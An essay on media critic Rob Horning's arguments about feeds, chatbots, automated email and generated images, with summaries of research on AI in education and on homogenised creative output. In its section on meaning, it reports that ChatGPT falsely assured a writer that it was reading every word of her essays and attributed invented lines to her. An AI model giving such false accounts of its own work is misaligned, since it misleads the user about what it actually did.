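# Rob Horning on large language models and automated content

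## Who Rob Horning is and what he argued before ChatGPT

Rob Horning is a critic of media and technology and the author of *Internal exile*, a newsletter about technology, art and philosophy. He had written about social media and consumer culture for more than a decade when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then he has turned much of his attention to generative AI, the models that produce text, images, sound or video on request. His main claim is that this technology treats communication as a chore for machines to take over, and culture as interchangeable material for feeds. A feed is a stream of items that a platform selects and orders for each user based on how it predicts they will respond. Horning developed much of this claim before ChatGPT, in his writing about Facebook, Spotify and TikTok.

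By January 2012 Horning was writing a column called *Marginal Utility* for PopMatters, a culture site. He took the title with him to The New Inquiry, an online magazine of criticism, where he became executive editor; his author page there lists posts up to December 2017. He was also an editor of Real Life, a magazine about living with technology that ran from 2016 to 2022. In January 2019 Real Life began sending out a weekly commentary, and the archive of its *Weekly Newsletter* now directs readers who want more to Horning's Substack newsletter, *Internal exile*. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, listed 359 issues of *Internal exile* by mid-2026. Some issues are only for paying subscribers.

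The 2019 newsletters have no byline in the archive, but the Substack address shows that Horning wrote them. *Substrate*, one reader's public collection of bookmarks, also lists them under his name and preserves excerpts.

### Feeds and the habit of not choosing

In *The overload*, an April 2016 post for The New Inquiry, Horning answered a magazine article about the end of the chronological feed. The article made the usual argument that people follow too many accounts, cannot sort what comes in, and therefore need an algorithm to do it for them. Horning replied that platforms first produce the overload, by pressing users to add friends and follow accounts, and then offer sorting as relief. He argued that sorting by hand is not especially hard, since anyone can make a Twitter list, and that the hard part is ignoring everyone who insists otherwise. In his view, users who believe them learn to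 be helpless and to like it, much as people enjoy being overpowered by what aesthetic theory calls the sublime.

He proposes advertising as the motive. Facebook can collect data by tracking browsing and likes even if people post nothing, so users' posts matter to the company mainly because they keep other users on the site. But ads fit awkwardly among conversations between friends. Facebook therefore mixes friends' messages, which make checking the site feel almost obligatory, with the kind of professionally made material that people are used to seeing alongside ads. Ideally for Facebook, users watch the result like television. The term "platform logic" can describe this incentive to hold attention, collect data on responses and sell access to users, along with its effect on what circulates.

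Horning infers intent from incentives here, and the inference is stronger for the ads than for the overload. A company that pushed people to add friends because it wanted to grow would produce the same overload of posts without planning to make its users passive.

Horning took the argument further in 2019. "Vanity metrics", his newsletter of September 6, responded to several platforms' experiment with hiding the public count of likes, supposedly for users' well-being. Horning dismissed that motive. In the passage that *Substrate* preserves, he describes a feed as a mixture of what advertisers have paid for and whatever makes the ads tolerable, and concludes that "algorithmic sorting is meant to make us indifferent to wanting particular things." In his account, passivity becomes enjoyable for its own sake. "The New Math", from November 15, applies the same idea to self-expression. Horning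 calls self-expression, which people believe is their reason for joining social media, "mainly an alibi" for the pleasure of being shown what they are supposed to see.

Horning develops the argument in two tweets from the same collection. In one, he compares scrolling to flipping television channels. People who used to look for something specific come to want the rhythm of flipping itself. The only choice they still make is to say "nope" over and over, and because they never settle on anything, they can't be disappointed by what they chose. In the other, dated February 13, 2019, he writes that subscribers to streaming services end up needing the delivery and not the thing delivered. Streaming is the product, and what is streamed is "eventually arbitrary". He asserts these claims in the tweets and gave his reasoning the following year.

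Horning's use of the word "content" changed over time. He headed a 2013 post, *Experiments in inertia*, with the remark that something changes when circulation trumps the importance of content, where the word has its older sense of what a piece says. In his later writing it usually means cultural material treated as interchangeable units that fill a channel, whatever each unit says. A song, a recipe and a report from a war are all content in this sense, because each can occupy the same slot in a feed.

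### The argument in full: TikTok in 2020

Horning's most complete argument before ChatGPT is in *I Write the Songs*, a Real Life essay he wrote soon after Donald Trump's August 2020 order threatening to ban TikTok. Some commentators feared that the app's Chinese owner could use its algorithm for propaganda, and one compared the process to training dogs with food. Others admired the algorithm, including the technology analyst Eugene Wei, who praised it for learning what people like while they simply watch. Horning thinks both camps overlook how users and algorithms shape each other. In his view, TikTok has to produce an audience that can enjoy it before it can persuade anyone of anything.

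To explain the mechanism, Horning draws on the music scholar Eric Drott. Streaming services first advertised their enormous catalogues, then their ability to find the perfect next song, which created a new scarcity out of abundance. Horning extends this to recommendation in general, which "invents what it pretends to discover": a desire that users can recognise as their own. It hardly matters what Spotify or TikTok recommends, as long as the recommendations keep coming, because the sequence gives people the sense of being someone with tastes.

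Horning gives a Marxist explanation for why people would hand over the work of wanting things to feeds. An economy that must sell ever more goods needs people who never stop wanting them, and keeping up with what to want takes effort. He borrows a parallel between workers and consumers from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler. Nineteenth-century factories deskilled workers by breaking skilled work into routine tasks, so workers needed and kept less skill. What remained was abstract labour, Marx's term for work considered only as a quantity of effort, regardless of who does it or what it makes. Twentieth-century consumerism did something similar to consumers, for example by replacing knowledge of how to cook with the microwave meal. For Horning, knowing what one wants is also a skill, and feeds take it over from their users.

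The Japanese critic Hiroki Azuma argues that fast food and the sex industry provide satisfactions that once required "troublesome communication" with someone else. Horning thinks recommendation algorithms work similarly, because they tell users what other people want and spare them the "friction" of dealing with those people.

He is uneasy about some of this. Late in the essay he calls his sources' vocabulary off-putting, with its talk of "systemic stupidity" and of consumers turned into animals, and he distrusts the suggestion of a correct way to consume. He prefers the critic Sianne Ngai's idea of the gimmick, which people see through and enjoy anyway. He had already admitted, at the start of a March 2019 newsletter in the Real Life archive, that he sometimes fell into the trap of assuming that technology companies want to dictate behaviour.

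The admissions are fair, but they leave a gap. Someone who opens TikTok with nothing in mind may have lost the habit of wanting particular things, or may just be tired and want a rest, like a television viewer in 1985. Telling these apart would require following the same people over time to see whether they search less or find it harder to name what they want. Horning offers no such evidence. He works from theory and from what companies and their admirers write about the products. He reports that Drott left open whether listeners care about this curation as much as the companies do.

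### Bots

Horning's writing about machines that talk began in 2016 with the opening paragraph of a Real Life collection, Horning, Avner and colleagues' *Bots*. The paragraph is about consciousness, which nobody can share or inspect in anyone else. He writes that people are in the same position with bots. They can change the code and the training data, but beyond that "we can only issue our orders and measure how compliant they are." A bot might report that it thinks, but nobody would have an incentive to believe it. The paragraph ends with a jab at economists, who insist that humans respond only to incentives. Horning predicts that people will demand equally self-centred bots, because they would find any other kind impossible to control. He is writing about the problem of other minds and how little people expect of one another, so it would be a stretch to read the paragraph as a theory of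 AI control.

He was more generous in *Bot Feelings*, an undated Real Life essay. Someone had built a Twitter bot that recombined his old tweets, and he found it flattering, sometimes plausible and a little insulting. The sociologist Sherry Turkle worries that people will come to prefer machines, which cater to them and require nothing in return. Horning disputes one premise of this worry, arguing that much human conversation is also scripted and exists to get a transaction done. He thinks talking to a bot need not debase anyone, and that wondering what sort of mind it might have could be practice for taking other unfamiliar minds seriously.

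Horning's own habits gave Turkle's view some support. In *En passant*, a 2013 post for The New Inquiry, he admitted that he preferred playing chess against a computer to playing a person, because it was less risky and losing to it brought no shame. More than ten years later, he began an issue of *Internal exile* by suggesting that people may use chatbots for "risk-free simulated sociality", with the search for information as the excuse (Reletter reproduces the opening).

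### How a large language model works

The bot that imitated Horning shuffled his phrases. Since 2022 he has written about large language models, programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The training software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that really follows more probable. Training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where xₜ is the token at position t. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's *Better language models*, the 2019 announcement of an early model called GPT-2, reported reasonable samples about half the time on heavily covered topics such as Brexit.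 It also described training GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews so that it could write a review for a given product category and star rating.

A model trained only in this way continues a text, and it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of requests with good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a second model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The tuned model answers in ways the raters tended to like, which matters for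 the dispute over whether such models produce "average" work. In *Reciprocal human investment*, Horning (2024) mentions pieceworkers who click yes or no on an endless series of language fragments to train the next models.

### What was new after 2022

Little of the vocabulary in Horning's 2024 essay was new. In 2020 he had used "deskilling" and "abstract labour" to describe what happens to consumers' desires, and in the essay he applies both terms to writing and conversation. He had also written about generated culture before. Real Life's newsletter of May 10, 2019 was about Dadabots, two researchers who had trained a neural network on a metal band's recordings. A week later, in a passage preserved in *Substrate*, Horning suggested that a listener might follow the model's learning as the composition and care less about any particular sounds. He sounds more curious than hostile there.

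In Horning's account of feeds, people still made the posts and videos, and users became passive as receivers. A language model lets them hand over the sending as well. In *TikTok as spectacle*, a blog post about one of Horning's essays, Belshaw observes that TikTok had offered watching, whereas Horning's concern with language models is the semblance of doing things. This shift also explains the phrase in the title of the 2024 essay, where Horning writes that "realness" depends on "reciprocal human investment", meaning that people at both ends put something into the exchange.

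This is in tension with *Bot Feelings*, where he defended paying attention to a bot's possible mind. The two can be partly reconciled. In 2024 he complains of agents that cannot reciprocate, and he includes the companies that chatbots speak for. Those companies have something to sell, unlike the stranger who made the Twitter bot as a joke.

Work also became more prominent in Horning's writing. He headed a 2015 post, *Do the Robot*, with the remark that the threat of automation is a good way to make workers "love what they do". *'AI' and the quest to redefine workers' autonomy* (Horning, 2023) develops this into a theory of management. He argues that software that simulates a job is useful to an employer even if it does the job badly, because the employer can threaten workers with it and measure them against it, and because building it turns workers' know-how into data that managers hold.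 His main example is Karen Levy's study of American long-haul trucking. The government required devices that log driving hours, companies then added monitors that track much more, and drivers kept their jobs but lost much of their discretion. On his account, language models would bring the same treatment to better-paid work that depends on judgment.

Levy's trucking case is good evidence about surveillance but only an analogy for language models, which the drivers were not using. Horning himself calls the reports of copywriters losing work to ChatGPT anecdotal. His assumption that automated work is worse work is also less sound now, because the models of 2026 are far stronger than those of 2023, but the argument about who controls the work does not depend on it.

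### What kind of critic he is

Horning writes about culture and political economy. He relies on Marx, Adorno, Baudrillard and, more recently, Lukács, and tends to start from a product, a company's publicity or someone else's article. In these writings he rarely discusses the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI, and when he does, he treats it as a distraction. In the 2023 essay he lists "will it enslave humanity?" among the questions that the phrase "artificial intelligence" invites, and objects that such questions move the harm capital already does into "a speculative future". The February 2019 newsletter on GPT-2, in Real Life's archive, opens with the dry observation that calling machine-learning research "dangerous" seems to help it get attention.

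Horning is objecting to how the fear of catastrophe is used. His objection gives readers a reason to be suspicious when a company advertises the power of its own product, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is, which he does not try to estimate.

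## Automated email and chatbots

Horning argues against automated communication in *Reciprocal human investment*, an essay that the Australian literary magazine Overland published in February 2024. Since ChatGPT's release, many people have warned that machine-written text will soon flood inboxes, shopping sites, search engines and social media. Horning thinks people were already overwhelmed. Those who give these warnings assume that somebody had been protecting users, but in his view the gatekeepers worked for advertisers and let through a steady stream of unwanted messages. He even suggests that ordinary advertising may gain a nostalgic, handmade charm once people can compare it with machine output.

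### Emails that nobody reads

The essay's main example comes from the writer Lincoln Michel, who had written in The New Republic about a Google demonstration video. In the video, AI summarises a person's unread emails and drafts replies. Michel supposed that the recipients would do the same, and asked how soon inboxes would overflow with emails that no human had read or written. He imagined the same happening in the rest of culture, with AI reviewing novels that nobody buys and compiling playlists that nobody hears.

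Horning admits that he was indifferent at first. Nobody will force him to read an AI critic on an AI novel, and the existence of such things might make him feel more at home where he is. Critics have also been making this prediction ever since autocomplete appeared, imagining two assistants that reply to each other with more and more text and less and less content.

Horning is interested in how this picture spreads from the office to everything else. The anthropologist David Graeber used the term "bullshit jobs" for paid work so pointless that even the people who do it cannot justify it. A good deal of office email feels like that, and few people would miss it. Horning worries that all communication will come to feel like "a chore to be optimised". Communication would then appear as what Marx called abstract labour. Each message would be an empty, interchangeable piece of work that one party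 can complete alone and can improve only by making it more efficient. An exchange in which two people work out a common purpose does not fit this description, because neither can do the other's half.

Marx's concept fits a customer-service reply, which a company pays someone to write, but not a note to one's sister. In Marx, different kinds of work, such as tailoring and weaving, become comparable because people sell what they make on a market. Horning never explains how the logic of paid work extends to personal messages.

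In *The American Fever Dream*, Dodik and Weigel (2026) offer an explanation based on "social doing", their term for whatever people put into building a connection with someone else. Some of it goes into friendships and shared meals, and some is sold, like the friendliness of a support worker reading from a script. They argue that the two mix online. A friend's wedding photos and a makeup tutorial mean different things to the viewer, but to the platform they are interchangeable if they bring in similar revenue. In their account, this mixing came before language models and gave developers both the data to train them and a kind of sociability that a machine could plausibly supply. The argument gives Horning's claim the history it lacks and connects that claim to his earlier account of feeds, but it is an interpretation based on company statements, press reports and other people's research.

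### Time saved and skill lost

Technology companies argue that machines will take over the dull messages and leave people free for the ones that matter. Horning's example is Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. In a 2018 statement that Horning quotes, Google said the feature saved people from typing over a billion characters a week, enough to fill a thousand copies of *The Lord of the Rings*. He calls the statistic bizarre because it treats imaginative writing as typing and assumes that effort saved on one document goes straight into a more rewarding one. The statistic doesn't measure what people did with the time they saved.

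Horning himself thinks automation deskills workers, making the tasks that remain more rote and tiring and requiring people to do more of them. He expects people to gradually lose the ability to write, and eventually the desire to, until communicating at all seems harder than before. He gives little evidence for this, but reasons that automation has had this effect on other work and that there is no reason to expect language to be different.

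Education researchers have tested something close to it, but their findings need careful handling. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reported that recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, rate AI highly, but that a new review judged them fatally flawed. Studies that can separate cause from effect are more reliable. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who updated a Stanford University review in November 2026, found only 52 papers with strong causal evidence, most of them randomised trials, in a repository of 1,686. They conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. Schwartz (2026), in the Education Week article *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, also reported mixed results, with caveats on almost every promising use.

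Several of the studies that Walker and colleagues summarise support Horning. Barcaui (2025) found that AI helped Brazilian undergraduates finish a presentation faster but lowered their scores on a surprise test of the concepts. Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Canadian undergraduates new to programming who had AI generate complete solutions did well on the task but showed limited understanding of the code. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) compared maths problems written in words with problems built around graphs, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. After ChatGPT's release, students on an American maths platform spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph ones.

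Contractor and Reyes (2026) is the study closest to Horning's subject because it deals with writing. American college students who mainly used AI to draft essays wrote better ones while they had it, but the gain vanished when they later wrote an essay unaided. This is weaker than Horning's prediction that people will get worse at writing. The analysis was also exploratory, so the result may be due to some other difference between the students rather than to using AI to draft.

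Other results go against him. In two studies in the review, American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI, and in one study the gains were still there days later. Earlier research on Turkish high-school pupils and American undergraduates had found the opposite. How students used the chatbot may explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

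All these students also differ from the people Horning has in mind. A student who skips practice may never acquire a skill, while Horning claims that an office worker who has written emails for twenty years will gradually lose one. Testing his claim would mean following competent writers for years, with and without AI, and measuring both their ability and their desire to write. The evidence in the Stanford review covers much shorter periods.

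Horning's claim that automation does not free people for better work is too sweeping, at least for teachers. Walker and colleagues report that AI cut the time teachers spent planning lessons without lowering the quality of the plans. Educators who received AI drafts or suggestions gave students more and better feedback in the same amount of time. They ended up doing more of the task, as Horning would expect, but the result is hard to describe as deskilling.

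### "Realness" and good faith

Michel's picture encourages nostalgia for a time when people meant what they wrote, but Horning distrusts that nostalgia. He thinks the flood of generated text creates the illusion that people have lost a purer form of communication, which a person could recover alone by being earnest enough. No message can meet that standard, so nothing ever seems real enough. He therefore argues that "realness" takes investment from both sides, and he expects generated content to make this "harder to perceive".

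The word "perceive" matters here. A long, considered email used to be fairly good evidence that someone had spent time on it, but it no longer proves much now that a model can produce one in seconds. This also hurts people who never use the technology, because their readers have less reason to believe they made an effort. Horning expects that people will find it harder to start a conversation with any expectation of good faith. He adds drily that AI will be very helpful to anyone who does not care about good faith.

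An experiment could test this by giving readers the same message and telling only some of them that AI wrote it. Classroom research offers less direct and mixed evidence. Walker and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Meyer and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, in which high-school and college students rated AI feedback as more useful, motivating and clear than feedback from educators, and learned about as much from it. Students who want to know what is wrong with an essay may not care whether anyone invested in telling them.

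The result of one randomised trial is more favourable to Horning. Giving teachers an AI support tool reduced their students' motivation and confidence. Perhaps the students noticed that their teachers were putting less of themselves into their teaching. But poorer teaching would have the same effect, and a broad teaching chatbot also lowered achievement among students whose teachers had been performing less well. Walker and colleagues think the harm may depend on which tasks teachers hand over and how.

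### Chatbots that people seek out

Near the end of the essay, Horning predicts that people will be unable to get away from chatbots, which will badger them through every channel on behalf of companies. He does not share the common fear that people will depend on chatbots too much or find them "adequately informative or emotionally satisfying". He expects the skills needed to talk to others, and even to oneself, would then weaken from lack of use. He closes with a joke about AI-generated books that read themselves, tell people what they are about and will not shut up.

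In 2025 he described something different. His remark about "risk-free simulated sociality" comes from the public opening of "And you twist the darkness in your fingers", which Reletter reproduces. There the search for information is an "alibi", as self-expression was in his 2019 newsletter, and the prompt is a pretext for what Horning calls an ersatz conversation. (The public opening of another 2025 post, "Petrified factuality", finds him rereading Georg Lukács on reification, the process by which relations between people come to look like things.)

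The two accounts are partly compatible. A company's chatbot can pester people who want to be left alone while another chatbot keeps willing users company, and a conversation can attract people without satisfying them, much as Horning thinks feeds do. Dodik and Weigel call automation "mediative" when a model supplies part of what its user would otherwise put into a relationship, and "substitutive" when it replaces the other person altogether. Michel's emails are mediative because a person is still at each end, however inattentive, while the ersatz conversation is substitutive.

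But the 2024 essay leaves out the second type and also plays down dependence, and people who look for an excuse to talk to a chatbot are at least on the way to depending on it. The later post reads like a correction, though Horning may not have meant it as one.

Interviews with users also suggest that he dismissed the emotional side too quickly. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* draws on diaries, interviews and focus groups with people who confide in chatbots. They know that the chatbot is neither real nor intelligent, but they describe the feelings it gives them as genuine. Some would prefer a close friend or a therapist but feel unable to reach either. These people are hardly using a search for information as cover, and "risk-free" is an odd description of intimate confessions that some had shared with no one else. Research of this kind can show that such attachments exist, but finding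 out how common they are would require a count of what a large, representative group of users asks for.

Some evidence also counts against the prediction that social skills will wither. Walker and colleagues report that AI tools designed to support well-being had some benefits for college students' resilience, sense of social connection and confidence in social situations, but no effect on measures of depression, anxiety or stress. A chatbot designed to keep people talking might have different effects.

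### Meaning without a speaker

One philosophical objection to Horning's language about "meaningless tokens" and "intrinsically empty" work is that a chatbot's sentences do have meaning. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) start from a conversation in which a writer named Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays. Its replies included assurances that it was reading every word and lines attributed to her that she had not written. Stone and Stojnić point out that anyone who calls those statements false has already accepted that they mean something.

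This creates a puzzle, because philosophers usually trace meaning to a speaker's intentions. On Paul Grice's influential account from 1957, to mean something is to intend to affect a listener's mind, partly by getting the listener to recognise that very intention. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have intentions like this, since developers tune them to produce text that scores well with raters, whatever it conveys. So three plausible claims conflict:

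- chatbots produce meaningful language;
- meaningful language requires a speaker with communicative intentions;
- chatbots have no such intentions.

Emily Bender and her colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", reject the first claim and say the reader supplies the apparent meaning. Cappelen and Dever reject the third and treat ChatGPT as a full agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, and their best evidence comes from human mistakes. A quiz contestant who says "rats" instead of "cats" when naming members of the family Felidae has said something false and loses the point. A doctor who accidentally texts a nurse a reminder meant for a child, about a test at four o'clock, has still sent a meaningful instruction. In both cases the words keep their public meaning although the speaker intended something else.

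Stone and Stojnić hold that a word has its ordinary meaning when whatever produced it selected it from a vocabulary whose history leads back through other users to the word's origin. "Racket" the noise and "racket" the sports equipment are separate words with separate histories. In training, a language model comes to represent them differently, because one appears near "din" and the other near "tennis". The model therefore selects one word or the other when it writes, unlike a wave that happens to leave the same letters in the sand. Stone and Stojnić compare the model to a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves even though the program has no intention of following the rules.

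*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay in the online journal nonsite, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It denies that training connects a model to the people earlier writers named, since training uses those writers' texts only as data about sequences of words. It argues instead that meaning comes from the designers, who built the system to produce true sentences, much as a thermostat's makers built it to display the true temperature. Stone and Stojnić rule this out on the grounds that designers do not choose what a chatbot writes and so cannot supply its meaning. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* offers a third option, which treats people's dealings with chatbots as a kind of fiction.

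Horning would have to partly concede the first two arguments. If one assistant proposes a meeting at three o'clock and another accepts, their emails are about a real time and place, and two people may turn up. Michel's loop can carry information even if nobody reads the text, so critics are wrong to assume that the text must lose all substance.

The claim about "realness" still holds, because it concerns what people do for each other. Stone and Stojnić themselves warn against confusing whether an utterance is meaningful with whether the system that produced it has asserted or meant anything. The nonsite essay includes a good example, an automated email from Bank of America telling "Samuel" that he has a chance to shop for his next car. A father and son, both named Samuel, share the email account, and the name still refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind.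 The message has a meaning and a subject, but there is no one for Samuel to have a conversation with.

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) draw on the enactive school of cognitive science, which treats language as something people do together. On their account, an utterance is always incomplete, since it answers another person or anticipates an answer, and it matters because the people involved have something at stake, which a language model does not. They also worry that people who get used to brushing off machines that talk will treat other people more callously, which is close to Horning's fear for good faith. Much of their conclusion follows from how they define language, though, and a reader who thinks of language mainly as a way to pass on information will not feel that the model lacks anything important.

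One problem with Horning's position is that he never specifies what counts as investment. He mocks Google for confusing writing with typing, so he cannot mean the labour of putting words on a page. But if writing is more than typing, a person can skip the typing and still mean every word. Someone who struggles in a second language might spend an hour with a chatbot getting a letter of condolence right, while someone else might type "sorry for your loss" unaided in four seconds. Horning's notion of *reciprocal human investment* gives no way to tell which of them has put more into the exchange, and the recipient may not be able to tell either.

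## Generated images in search, and whether models produce averages

In *Dialectic of simulation*, the June 19, 2024 issue of *Internal exile*, Horning (2024) turns from messages to records. Only the first two paragraphs are public. They respond to *AI Images in Google Search Results Have Opened a Portal to Hell*, an article published the day before by the technology site 404 Media. To check whether a picture of Taylor Swift was real, its reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, typed a description of the picture into Google's image search. The results included two generated pictures of Swift, one from a Pinterest page and one from a site that makes such images. Other searches returned generated pictures of celebrities in swimsuits, with no sign that they were fake. In a few, the celebrities looked like children.

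### From query to prompt

Horning uses this report to predict how image search will develop. A search engine can treat a query as a prompt, generate pictures on the spot, then store the ones people click on and serve them again to anyone with a similar query. The most popular searches will draw on the largest stock of pictures, sorted by earlier users' clicks. An archive of real photographs then matters mainly as "feedstock" for a model, which refines it into a cleaner instance of whatever concept someone asked for.

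Horning borrows his vocabulary here from Plato, for whom every actual horse is an imperfect copy of an ideal one. A photograph shows a particular horse on a particular day, perhaps with mud on its legs. He complains that generated results treat such details as flaws, as if a simulated horse were better information about horses than a photograph. Cybernetic Forests' *The Hypothetical Image* describes something similar inside an image model. The training pictures labelled "archive" together form a "central abstraction" from which the model samples, and none of them reappears in the output.

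Maiberg's findings do not show a search engine working this way. Other sites had published both pictures of Swift and Google only indexed them, so nobody's query acted as a prompt. Horning's first paragraph is mostly about what could happen, but in the second he writes that the difference between a query and a prompt is being "deliberately collapsed". The public part of the 404 Media report contains no evidence of intent, and a ranking system that failed to recognise fakes would produce the same results.

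His point about particulars is stronger. Digital Trends' *Fake AI images are showing up in Google search* reported that the first result in a search for the singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole was a picture of a smiling man on a beach, made with the image generator Midjourney and posted to a forum for its users. People who search for a singer by name want to see that singer, so an ideal picture of a man on a beach is no use to them.

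In Vice's *An AI Generated Content Empire Is Spreading Fake Celebrity Images on Google*, a Google spokesperson defended the company's image results, saying that good pictures were easy to find for the queries in question. The spokesperson added that when low-quality material ranks highly, Google fixes the problem for a whole range of queries. On this account, generated pictures are a quality problem that better ranking can solve.

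Google search as a whole has since moved closer to what Horning describes. In *Google's acidification of the internet*, Gallagher (2026) objected to Google's announcement in May 2026 that AI would drive all of its search. He expects Google to answer questions from webpages without sending anyone to them, so that people lose their reason to make webpages. Such software does treat a query as a prompt, but it summarizes existing pages rather than inventing a photograph.

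### Three meanings of "average"

A common criticism of generative AI is that it produces averages. Horning does not use the word in the public part of his post, and people mean at least three things by it. One is the mean of the training data, as when someone overlays a thousand portraits and gets a blurred face that matches none of them. Another is the most probable continuation, the word or image that most often follows a prompt. The third is a narrow range across many outputs, so that everyone who asks gets much the same thing, even if it is unusual.

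An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Suppose a model must continue the sentence "The widow opened the letter and", and only five words are possible.

| Next word | Probability after training on text | Factor from raters' preferences | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| wept | 0.40 | 4 | 0.678 |
| sighed | 0.25 | 2 | 0.212 |
| froze | 0.20 | 1 | 0.085 |
| laughed | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.021 |
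| sneezed | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

If the model samples from the first set of probabilities a thousand times, it will write "wept" about 400 times and "sneezed" about 50 times, so unusual continuations still appear, though rarely. It never writes a blend of the five words, because no such word exists. A model that always chose the most probable word would write "wept" every time, but developers decide whether to use that setting, and training on prediction does not require it.

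Preference tuning changes the probabilities themselves. The standard version balances pleasing raters against staying close to the original model. At the best balance, an answer's new probability is proportional to p × e^(r/β), where p is its old probability, r is its score and β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. Real systems score whole answers, but the arithmetic is the same for single words. In the table, raters find weeping apt and sneezing silly, so e^(r/β) is 4 for "wept" and 0.2 for "sneezed". The last column shows each old probability multiplied by its factor, then rescaled so that the results add up to 1.

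A thousand samples now contain about 678 widows who weep and four who sneeze. The chance that two users get different words, 1 − Σp², falls from about 0.73 to 0.49. The raters' taste narrowed the range of words, and raters who enjoyed surprises could have widened it.

Horning's ideal forms are closer to the most probable picture, with all the typical features and nothing accidental, than to a mean, which would be a blur rather than the "cleaner and clearer" picture he describes. But his argument best supports the claim about a narrow range. Clicks, like the raters' factors in the table, raise the chances of whatever people already liked, so they would narrow the results even if the model were perfectly varied.

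More variety would not fully answer Horning, because even very different fake photographs of Taylor Swift would not record anything that happened. Belshaw's *Serious art, influencers, and AI* quotes another of Horning's posts, "Empire of the senseless", on art's power to hold open the gap between what exists and what can be "predictively generated".

### Evidence that the range narrows

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, make the broadest case that language models cause homogenisation, a measurable fall in the variety of what many people or models produce. Their review, which *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in 2026, covers language, viewpoints and styles of reasoning. In one study they cite, Indian participants who wrote with a model's help about subjects such as food produced essays more like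 those of Americans.

They blame lopsided training data, preference tuning and prediction itself, which they say smooths over outliers. The claim about prediction is too strong, since a model that has only learned to predict can still produce the sneezing widow. They also describe a feedback loop in which people pick up the habits of models and later models learn from what those people write. The review does not estimate how large any of these effects is.

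*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports that people working with AI produced less diverse ideas than people working alone. Across six comparisons with 1,017 participants, the pooled effect was g = −0.863 (95% confidence interval −1.328 to −0.398), a difference of roughly 0.86 standard deviations. This effect is large, but it is based on a small number of comparisons.

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared human fiction with stories that models wrote alone. The researchers took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave every prompt to five recent models. With the originals, this made 61,608 stories of about 5,000 words each. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, then coded each story for 304 features, such as how often the plot jumps in time. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of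 the AI stories and 52% of the human ones. There were no subplots in 79% of the AI stories and 57% of the human ones.

The human stories were also more varied, lying on average 22% farther from the centre of their own group than the AI stories did from theirs. They were rarer too, with a mean rarity percentile of 0.71 against 0.49 (d = 0.83, again in standard deviations). The difference in rarity is partly due to the study's design. Russell and colleagues measured rarity by a story's distance from the 25 stories most like it, and five in six stories came from a model, so an AI story had more potential neighbours. The measure of spread avoids this problem. Although it compares thousands of stories by human authors with those of one model at a time, that is the relevant comparison if many writers come to rely on the same model.

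*StoryScope* is also good evidence against the idea that models produce averages. The models' stories form a cluster of their own, whereas an average of human fiction should lie near the middle of the human stories. Even the model closest to the human centre was farther from it (6.2 units) than any two models were from each other (6.0 at most). The models seem to share a style that few human authors use.

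### Where variety survives

How much variety people lose depends on what they leave to the model. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along a chain of six stages, from a plan to a second revision. In some chains a different person did each stage, and in others GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, did all six. Their diversity score, which measures how much stories written from the same prompt differ from one another, was 0.53 for the all-human chains and 0.19 for the all-AI ones. However, raters found the AI stories more creative (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7).

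Li and colleagues then gave a person one job in an otherwise automated chain. When the person did the planning, the final diversity score rose to 0.358 with no significant loss of creativity. When the person did the revising, it rose to 0.401, but average creativity ratings were lower. Having the person only comment on the AI's drafts made little difference (0.214). No single human role made the stories as varied as those from the all-human chains.

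*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of metaphors, also found that the loss was concentrated where AI supplied the ideas. These results fit quite well with Horning's worry, in his 2020 essay, about handing over the work of wanting things, because deciding what a story should be about is close to that.

Using several models also helps. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, first confirmed the usual result that AI ideas are less diverse than human ones. This held in all five datasets they analysed, with effects from small (d = 0.38) to very large (d = 5.54). They then asked models for products that college students might buy. A pool with equal numbers of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763 for diversity, against 0.773 for students' ideas, and the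 difference was not statistically significant. This does not prove that the two are equally diverse, but no single model came as close to the students' score.

Some instructions also made the ideas more varied. When Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o a series of random personas, such as a nursing student who works nights, its score rose from 0.679 to 0.757. Telling it to make existing ideas bolder, and then bolder again, lowered the score to 0.575, because many of the products ended up with a scent. Each scented product might look original by itself, so a judge who sees one at a time can miss how narrow the range is.

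*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports a writing experiment in which two assistants with different roles preserved more diversity of ideas across essays than a single assistant did.

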